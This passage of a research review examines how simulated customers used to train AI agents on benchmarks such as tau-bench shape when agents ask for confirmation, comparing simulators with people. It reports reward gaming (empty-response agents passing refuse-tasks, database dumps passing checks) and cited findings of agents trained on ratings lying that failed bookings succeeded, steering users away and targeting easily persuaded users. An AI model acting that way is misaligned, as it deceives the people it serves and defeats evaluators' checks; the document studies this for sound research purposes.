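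A simulated user can also deflect questions by accident. When a call to the simulated user failed during training, Chen, Jiang and colleagues' software substituted a random stock reply, such as "I'm not sure about that. You can decide what's best." That reply is harmless for a mathematics problem, but in answer to "Shall I cancel the ticket?" it would teach the agent that asking makes no difference. The stricter user that stopped the clarifier from asking vague questions might have a similar effect on confirmation requests. "Shall I go ahead?" is brief and generic, and a user instructed to be curt might well reply "Just do what I asked", even if the agent was about to do something else.

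An agent that asks can also fail the whole task if the simulated user ends the conversation too soon. According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, an audit of its simulators found that premature endings were a common failure, and Sierra patched the simulation logic. Such endings would especially hurt an agent that had just asked for approval, because it would have no turn left to act if the customer said yes and hung up. If it had acted first, the database would already be correct.

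Simulated users who refuse too often also discourage agents from asking for confirmation, because under a final-state reward an agent can lose more from their mistaken refusals than it gains from the errors they catch. Even a user without a difficult personality can refuse by mistake if it lacks information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested automated checks that could reject an agent's changes to the database in τ²-bench. In the conversations Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary they used omitted facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Im did not train agents with these checks, but a simulated user missing the same information would penalize agents for asking.

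A final-state reward doesn't offset these pressures, because it doesn't depend on consent. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to examine successful τ-bench conversations by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and domain. The violations include misstating the policy and inventing details as well as breaking authorization rules, so the figures don't show how often agents skipped a required confirmation. But training on the benchmark's score would reinforce all of these conversations as successes.

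### Rewards for doing nothing

An agent can also avoid a decision by never attempting the action. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should turn down, such as a ticket change that the policy forbids. For these tasks, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that they make up 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of them without looking anything up or knowing any of the rules.

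This do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. It would also have beaten several later models on the same benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores of 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1, although Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54%. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by printing the whole database, because the scoring only checks whether the agent's messages contain certain text.

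This is a misleading baseline for a test, and in training it could push an unskilled agent toward inaction. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt succeeds 5% of the time when the task requires a change to the database. All eight attempts will fail in about 66% of these groups, and the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns 0. When the right outcome is to change nothing, suppose the agent leaves the database alone half the time. Nearly every group then contains both successes and failures, and training reinforces the attempts that changed nothing. Early in training, the agent would get a much clearer signal for leaving the database alone than for changing it correctly.

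Acting is risky under this reward because most possible failures occur in calls that change something. Cuadron and colleagues found that, in τ-bench conversations by three models, each additional deviation in such calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks.

It is unclear whether trained agents become passive. The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained on τ-bench improved substantially on airline tasks, which suggests that they didn't simply stop acting. But some of the gain may have come from declining requests more often, which a total score wouldn't show. Zhao and colleagues also stopped requiring agents to give customers certain facts. This may have added to the tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, since a customer who only wants information needs no change to the database.

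The opposite fault, acting when no action is called for, is easier to find in untrained use. Im recorded every database change in 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. Without automated checks, agents changed the database in a task that called for no change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database are useful because they penalize agents that act when they should refuse. However, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that checked the rules and refused from one that did nothing.

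#### Whether later versions fixed it

Later versions corrected many tasks but kept the scoring rule that rewards doing nothing. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes success in τ²-bench as matching the expected final database and making any required communications. A silent agent would fail the communication requirement only in tasks that require it to tell the customer something. For the release with more than 75 task fixes, *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes the official scoring as an exact match of the final database.

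The fixes were meant to correct faulty answer keys and instructions. Princeton HAL's cleaned set of airline tasks likewise leaves out tasks because their grading or specifications are faulty, not because the agent should refuse. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the expected behavior in τ³-bench's airline tasks typically covers only the final outcome, such as whether the agent approves a cancellation.

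The 38% figure is for the original tasks and may no longer hold, since some of the corrections changed the right outcome. A developer could find the current figure by running an agent that declines everything.

### Winning the yes

If the reward is the user's approval, an agent can learn to manipulate the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. One of their settings resembles τ-bench. A user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the agent's call to the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the call or the error, and tends to rate the agent badly if it admits that something went wrong.

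During training, the agent learned three ways to avoid admitting that the booking had failed. It falsely said that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), or acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more information. That request for information is an empty question that postpones the admission and the bad rating. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved properly in this setting.

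Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from learning to lie about success, but the agent instead learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch.

In another setting, where users sought advice about personal problems, only 2% of the simulated users would rate harmful encouragement highly. The agent learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who mixes a few easily persuaded approvers with many careful ones may get an agent that treats the two groups differently, and average results would hardly show it.

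These experiments are direct evidence about ratings but only indirect evidence about confirmation requests. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. A final-state reward also gives some protection, because an agent that gets a yes to the wrong action still scores 0. But it doesn't discourage the agent from pressuring a customer who refuses the action in the answer key, since overcoming that refusal raises the score. The protection disappears if the agent earns a point for each accepted proposal, as in the formal model of Nathani and colleagues. The agent could then score higher by leaving out the price or the cancellation fee than by proposing something the user wants.

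Later evidence is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. The clarifier that learned to ask vague questions had also learned what its simulated user responded to, though it didn't deceive anyone. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated them.

Im's study shows that a model judging the transcript would be a poor replacement for the user's judgment. In one conversation, the agent cancels a reservation against policy, but the conversation ends politely and the judge passes it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy or the full transcript. A judge based on a stronger model passed 6. When also given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.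 As a training reward, the lenient judge would favor smooth conversations over permitted actions, and the strict one would penalize most correct conversations.

### Whether better rewards would be enough

There is a good case that all of these habits come from bad rewards, and that developers should fix those and leave the simulated user alone. A reward that accounted for the size of a loss and checked for consent would remove much of the advantage of doing nothing or acting without permission. Chen, Jiang and colleagues' results show that changing the reward can change how much an agent asks. Sierra names "interaction-sensitive reward functions" as a direction for future work, and later designs reward a question according to the value of its answer.

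The vague questions are the best evidence against relying on rewards alone. Deng and colleagues already rewarded the clarifier for the information its questions brought out, which is close to what someone trying to fix the problem through rewards would propose. With a cooperative simulated user, the clarifier learned to ask "Anything else?" They then changed the simulated user's behavior and kept the reward.

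Their comparison of rewards is weaker evidence than it looks. Training on information gain gave 17.3% success in the airline domain, compared with 10.0% for training on the goal's probability after the answer. But the two rewards differ only by the goal's probability before the question. That probability is the same for every question in a group, so subtracting it shouldn't change the advantages unless the two versions treated silence differently. Some of the 7-point gap may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

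If a simulated user always agrees, its answers carry no information about whether an action is right, so no reward based on those answers can teach the agent when to ask for confirmation. A developer could instead label risky actions in advance and reward the agent for asking before taking them. That might well teach the agent when to ask, but it would still have no practice with a customer who notices a wrong date in the proposal and says no.

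## How simulated users differ from people

The habits an agent learns from a simulated user will suit real customers only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like them. In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the tasks and the agent the same.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

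Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read a scenario, played the customer, ended the chat when the task seemed finished and filled in a survey. Three groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.2 then did the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer. Of these models, 27 were role-played simulators, meaning ordinary assistant models prompted to act as a user. Developers had fine-tuned the other four to simulate users or to write more like people.

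The User-Sim Index (USI) sums up how closely a simulator resembles people, on a scale from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 covers communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- D2 covers how much information the user gives and how early.
- D3 covers expressions of doubt or certainty, and the user's own questions.
- D4 covers reactions to errors, such as emotion, accusations and changes of approach.
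- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, across five bands of task difficulty.
- Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

D1 to D4 are averages of simpler measures. On each of these, a simulator scores 200·min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores about 7 for short messages.

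The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached a USI of 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The gap was widest in communication style, where no simulator scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

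### What the differences could do to a confirmation

These are some of the differences behind the scores.

| Customer's messages | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers (such as order numbers) per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
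| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Use accusatory language | More often | Less often |

Zhou and colleagues didn't test how any of these differences affects confirmation requests, so the effects described here are inferences.

Short replies give the agent less to check. In one retail task, the customer simulated by GPT-4o answers, "I confirm that I want to return only the air purifier", and adds the order number and refund method. That reply repeats the whole action, so an agent that had planned something else could notice the mismatch. If a person just types "yes", the agent can't detect the mismatch from the reply, and after a "no" it still has to find out what is wrong.

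If a simulated customer supplies every detail early, the agent makes fewer mistakes that a confirmation could catch, so it will learn to undervalue asking. In the running example with a perfectly attentive user, raising the chance of a wrong action from 2% to 6% would lower the asking threshold from 65 to about 21. Newer models still volunteer too much. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reveal much more of the task in their first message than people do, and repeat themselves more.

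A yes is harder to interpret when the user sounds unsure. When GPT-4o plays the user, it tends to write things like "I think I might want to return this item" even when its scenario makes clear what the user wants. An agent trained with it could learn to treat a hesitant yes as a firm one, and wrongly do the same with people who really are unsure. Extra politeness probably matters less, though an agent used to "yes, please" might misread a curt "fine".

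The lack of accusations and the readiness to change approach are more worrying, because they suggest that simulated customers go along with the agent after a mistake. In one airline task, the agent had trouble finding the right reservation. When it asked a human customer to confirm the changes, the person answered "No" and then twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for Seattle to Dallas, not New York to Chicago as the customer had said. The simulated customer apologized, then told the agent to add three bags to it anyway. Zhou and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either reaction occurs. Their D4 measures don't isolate reactions to errors either, because they count words in all of the customer's messages.

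### Success rates and people's own verdicts

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with all four fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned models' trouble following the scenario.

They call the simulated version an "easy mode", but people playing a part also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed τ-bench retail conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the 14-point difference in success may therefore come from participants who misread or only partly followed their scenario.

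People's judgments matched the automatic reward poorly. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.168. Some of the mismatch comes from answer keys that are wrong or omit acceptable outcomes. In other cases, participants presumably didn't notice that the booking was wrong, and might well have approved the mistake if the agent had asked. If so, replacing the automatic reward with people's satisfaction would reward the agent for errors nobody noticed.

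A simulated user's satisfaction is an even weaker guide. GPT-5.1 gave the agents higher ratings than people did, both for how human-like they were and for whether it would use them again. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that asks for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered image files and to one that delivered only the prompts for making them.

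### Who has measured the answer to "Shall I proceed?"

None of these realism studies compares how often people and simulated users approve right and wrong proposals. The User-Sim Index counts doubtful questions such as "are you sure?", but doesn't measure approvals or refusals. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares features such as emotion, knowledge, message length and typing errors. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) sorts users' replies into six classes, one of which includes acceptance, but doesn't separate approval of an action from other kinds of agreement.

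The data for such a comparison may already exist. τ-bench's policies require the agent to get a yes before it changes anything, so Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations with people probably contain many confirmation requests. Someone would have to label each proposal as right or wrong and count the replies. For now, the closest evidence comes from two studies of disagreement in other settings.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated user replies in 1,777 real chatbot conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulator read each conversation and wrote the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right.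 When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model considered false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, even though it was playing the person who held that belief, compared with 12.2% for real users.

Luna behaved more like a fact-checker than like someone with a position of their own, so simulators are not simply too agreeable. If it answered confirmation requests in the same way, it would catch more errors than people do when general knowledge can expose them, but no more when they depend on what the customer wants. The result varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges and endorsements much as people did, but pushed back far more often overall. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to people's but didn't make it respond more to being challenged.

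Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers had their own money at stake, and 793 of them paid. At selected points, a simulator with the customer's profile wrote the next message in place of the real one. Among customers who didn't end up buying, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages considered the offer, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?"

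The simulator turned refusals into further discussion, while decisions to buy stayed at 4.3%. If this carries over to confirmation, an agent would get too little practice with customers who say no and stop replying. Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This brought its behavior much closer to that of customers who didn't buy, but also made it resist too much when playing customers who had gone on to buy.

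### Which people the simulator resembles

A simulator can match the average person and still represent many people poorly. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty and recruited about 40 people for most groups.

In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap persisted after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. The simulated results also matched those of the white speakers more closely, with a calibration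 error of 11.7 points compared with 20.3 for the Black speakers.

The agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, in 25.2% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, 39.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 32.2% with simulated users. A confirmation request that lists the details gives the customer a chance to catch such mistakes. An agent trained with a single simulator might therefore learn to ask for confirmation too rarely with the people it misunderstands most.

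The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simulated users in this study were also more polite than people, and asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people.

### Customers who are difficult on purpose

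The simulator in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* produces four difficult behaviors. A language model adds three requests for services that the agent's tools can't provide. The simulator goes off topic by mixing in remarks from a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them. Impatience starts when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and becomes more likely each time. Incomplete messages are either very short or cut off partway.

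The table shows success rates on τ-bench for three of the five agents tested.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Off-topic talk | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Off-topic talk lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative user across all five agents and both test beds. Impatient customers made every agent apologize much more, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed in each conversation.

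Training on conversations with difficult users helped a small model. After learning to imitate only successful conversations with cooperative users, Qwen2.5-3B solved 91.6% of booking tasks with cooperative users but 61.2% with users who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with all four difficult behaviors to the training data raised the success rate for unavailable-service requests to 85.7% without lowering the rate for cooperative users.

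A separate check stops the simulated customer from ending the conversation while the agent is waiting for approval. This keeps the tasks solvable but removes an important difficulty with confirmation, because even the impatient customer never leaves when the agent asks, "Shall I go ahead?"

### Writing realism into the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by describing real people's behavior in its prompt. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

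Some features improved. Polite messages, for example, fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and frustration didn't increase. The calibration error worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment shows that correcting one habit can make another worse, but it tested only one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

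Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that models also exaggerate what a prompt tells them to do. Given the instruction "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o said it was upset. When Zhu and colleagues removed such instructions from τ-bench's retail scenarios, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer rose from 60.5% to 77.2%. Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore came from how a particular model acted out its instructions.

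The researchers instead extracted 7,275 profiles from real users' chatbot conversations. Each profile pairs a writing habit with examples from the user's messages, which show the simulator how strongly to apply the habit. A judge model compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects of behavior. With profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge already matched 93% of the time without a profile. On the other four aspects, match rates rose from 6–8% to 26–39%, so most simulated conversations still didn't match the originals on each of these aspects.

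Three of the failures they describe show how a more realistic manner can change what the customer authorizes:

- A customer with a terse style wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. Without the profile, the simulated customer had named the two.
- A customer who should have held out for a refund, then given up without cancelling, told the agent to go ahead and cancel at the first opportunity. The profile was of a hesitant, agreeable person.
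- A customer who wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" wanted compensation, but the agent took it as a request to cancel.

The first and third are useful tests because real people write unclear messages. In the second, the style instructions overrode the customer's decision, so training would reward or penalize the agent for an answer the scenario's designer never intended. A developer who wants realistic wording needs to specify the customer's decision separately from the style.

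### Starting from recorded sessions

Recordings of people at work can also be used to build a simulator, since they show what people objected to as well as how they write. But a recording can't simply be replayed with a new agent, because the original replies may no longer make sense. For example, a programmer's complaint that the agent committed code too early doesn't fit if the new agent waits.

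*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns a recorded coding session into a model of the user's intentions. For each thing the user wanted, the model lists criteria for accepting the work and the conditions that led the user to ask for it or drop it. After each turn by a new agent, a language model judges the agent's actions against these criteria, updates the list and writes the next reply in the user's style. The simulated user therefore objects to a commit only if it is premature.

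Kim and colleagues tested SWE-WhatIf's simulator by replaying 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the original user had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the second version should score higher for completing the work without extra effort from the user. It did so in 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulator, counting ties as half. With a simulator built from a script of the user's recorded messages, the figure was 55.6%, which was not reliably better than chance. The scripted simulator passively accepted the agent's work or just told it to continue at least once in 96.1% of its replays, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf's simulator.

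The simulated replies scored only 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, and about half of the replays included a request the user had never made. A further problem for confirmation is that a recording shows the errors a person objected to, but not necessarily the ones they missed. A simulator that checks every criterion after every turn may therefore catch more errors than the person it represents.

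### What the comparisons can support

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers keep using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, which are practical because simulators are fast and repeatable. People would then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

If a simulator inflates every agent's score equally, the best agent still ranks first, so the simulator is still useful for testing. The bias is a bigger problem in training, because the agent changes in response to whatever earns reward. A simulated customer who agrees slightly too readily might not affect a ranking, but could teach an agent that its proposals need little detail.

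The human studies also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% named English as their main language. They could see some of the agent's tool activity, which τ-bench's simulated customer can't. A judge model also screened out conversations in which the participant hadn't played the part properly, which may have removed some of the people most likely to approve a request without reading it.

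Participants in both τ-bench studies were also playing a role. They lost nothing if the agent cancelled the wrong reservation, so they may have checked its proposals less carefully than real customers would. Or they may have checked more carefully, because they had written instructions in front of them. Chen adds that someone who has been told to buy a flight doesn't decide whether to buy it. The matchmaking customers did decide whether to spend their own money, but they were responding to a sales pitch rather than checking an agent's work before it acted.

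## What changes when only the simulated user changes in training

A simulated user can differ from real people in many ways that don't affect the agent training with it. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to train the same agent several times, changing only the simulated user, and compare the results. A few have done this, mostly to see whether the agent becomes more successful rather than whether it asks better questions.

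### Role-played and fine-tuned users

Suh and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, in open-ended conversation. Every training run started from the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and used the same GRPO algorithm and the same two judge models, which scored whole conversations. The four simulated users all came from one 14-billion-parameter model. The first was a basic role-played user with only a goal and instructions to act like a person. The second opened with a real person's first message, and the third had a persona, such as someone impatient. The fourth was fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

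In a later test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user won 50.6% of the time against the untrained assistant, so that training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of the time against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played user.

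People didn't try the assistants trained with the other two role-played users. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real conversations, which other judge models scored against checklists. On this set, the win rate over the untrained assistant was 55.4% after training with the basic role-played user, 59.9% with the real first message, 61.3% with personas and 68.4% with the fine-tuned user. Personas closed almost half the gap between the basic user and the fine-tuned one.

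Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including a second fine-tuned one based on newer conversations. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-played user | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
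| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-played user would have found the trained assistants almost equally good. Differences between the assistants appeared when the user changed, and with the fine-tuned user those differences also grew as the conversation went on.

The benefit depended on the task. On WildBench's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items than the one trained with the basic role-played user, but the two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem solving than on handling the user. Some tasks require both, such as cancelling a reservation when the agent needs the customer's help to identify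 the right one. The experiments had no tool actions for the user to approve, and the main results don't measure how often the assistants asked questions.

### Larger and stronger simulators

Simulating the user with a more capable model doesn't reliably produce a better assistant. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona-based user with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant didn't improve significantly. Size did help when the simulator was fine-tuned. The assistant's win rates over the untrained one were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A larger fine-tuned model learns to predict people's messages more accurately, whereas a larger role-played model may only write more fluently.

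*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with the stronger GPT-4o as the simulated user in training, across environments that include travel planning, guessing games and a version of τ-bench. Agents trained with GPT-4o generally scored higher, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, and Qian and colleagues think this match probably explains the advantage. Agents still learned substantially with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with it averaged 0.57 across the environments, compared with 0.31 for an untrained agent four times its size.

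A small experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. The researchers trained two agents on τ²-bench's retail tasks, one with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, that pattern had disappeared. The results were noisy and each customer was used in only one training run, so neither model was clearly better to train with.

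Real people can be easier for an agent to work with than a simulator. In a game where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, Qian and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with GPT-4o as the simulated user. GPT-4o typically answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints.

### A simulator trained to be difficult

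Phan and colleagues built a simulator, MIMESIS, specifically to train agents. The model first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these it learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on 23 existing simulation tasks and a new one, in which it had to act out a difficult behavior with a customer-support agent.

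Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to identify 13 such behaviors in the same 2,155 conversations:

- **Information:** judging an answer by an unstated standard (the most common), not fully answering clarifying questions, omitting facts and then blaming the agent, asserting something false, and contradicting an earlier statement.
- **Goals:** adding requirements late, switching goals, ruling out the options a solution depends on, insisting on something impossible, packing too much into one request, and abandoning the task.
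- **Manner:** demanding speed without saying what is wrong, and belittling the agent.

The reward depended most on whether the simulator showed the assigned behavior and did so at a suitable moment. It was halved if the simulator announced the behavior ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of acting it out. A third of the examples called for no difficult behavior, so that the simulator would still learn to cooperate. The 13 behaviors don't include approving a wrong action without reading the request, so a simulator could reproduce them all and still approve actions too easily.

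To see how hard each kind of user makes τ-bench, Phan and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed the customer.

| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 63.6% |
| Three leading assistant models, role-playing | 82.4% to 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, without training as users | 47.6% and 48.7% |
| Simulators trained for the purpose | Within 10.3 points of the rate with people |

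In the 451-person comparison, the figure for people was also 63.6%, but the agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the 20-point gap between people and the leading models may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. This would also affect the calibration error, which was 0.069 for the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS and 0.188 for GPT-5.5 as the customer.

Phan and colleagues then trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter agent in five of Qian and colleagues' eight environments, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with MIMESIS. They tested both versions in all eight environments, with nine simulators not used in training. The version trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the version trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with every simulator, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. They did not test either version with people.

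The average hides large differences between tasks. When the test user was Ditto-8B, another purpose-built simulator, the agent solved 14.5% of the τ-bench tasks whichever user it had trained with. Training with the more realistic user lowered its travel-planning score from 14.5 to 11.7. The largest rise, from 174.5 to 206.3, was in a task it hadn't trained on, where it asks clarifying questions to find out what the user wants. (This score adds up the rewards from every turn, so it can exceed 100.) The agent also got better at persuading the user to change their mind (42.5 to 63.5) and working out a hidden rule about numbers (6.4 to 19.2). With this test user at least, the more realistic training user improved the agent's clarifying questions but not its performance on the kind of task where it would ask for confirmation.

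MIMESIS's private thoughts can also help train the agent. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that has seen the note then scores the original reply, and training gives more weight to words that the note made more probable. This raised the average score to 31.1. But the notes depend on what the simulated user notices, so if it misses a wrong date, the note is unlikely to explain why the agent should have checked.

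### Replies that arrive incomplete

GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference helped. Bao and colleagues varied only how much of the customer's messages reached the agent. The same model always played the customer, with the same knowledge and goals. The first message always arrived whole, but each later sentence had a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 of being replaced with "[inaudible]" before it reached the agent. The customer didn't know which sentences had been lost.

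They trained agents with GRPO on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | Retail, complete replies | Retail, 0.4 masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 0.4 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
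| 0.2 masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.4 masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training agents with incomplete replies did not reliably prepare them for such replies. In retail, the agent trained with complete replies did at least as well as the others even when 40% of sentences were missing. In ToolWOZ, training with a masking rate of 0.2 appeared to add 2.5 points, but repeated runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing masking rates or raising them gradually during training did not clearly help either.

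#### Why more questions didn't help

To get the agent to ask customers to repeat what was lost, Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning it that replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. With 40% of sentences masked, success in ToolWOZ changed by +1.9 points for the untrained agent and −1.2 for the trained one, both within the noise.

To measure the value of a question, the researchers took 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed something the agent needed, then continued copies of each one in different ways. These copies are called counterfactual forks because they are identical up to the point where they diverge.

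| Change at the fork | Gain over the masked conversation | Share of the loss recovered |
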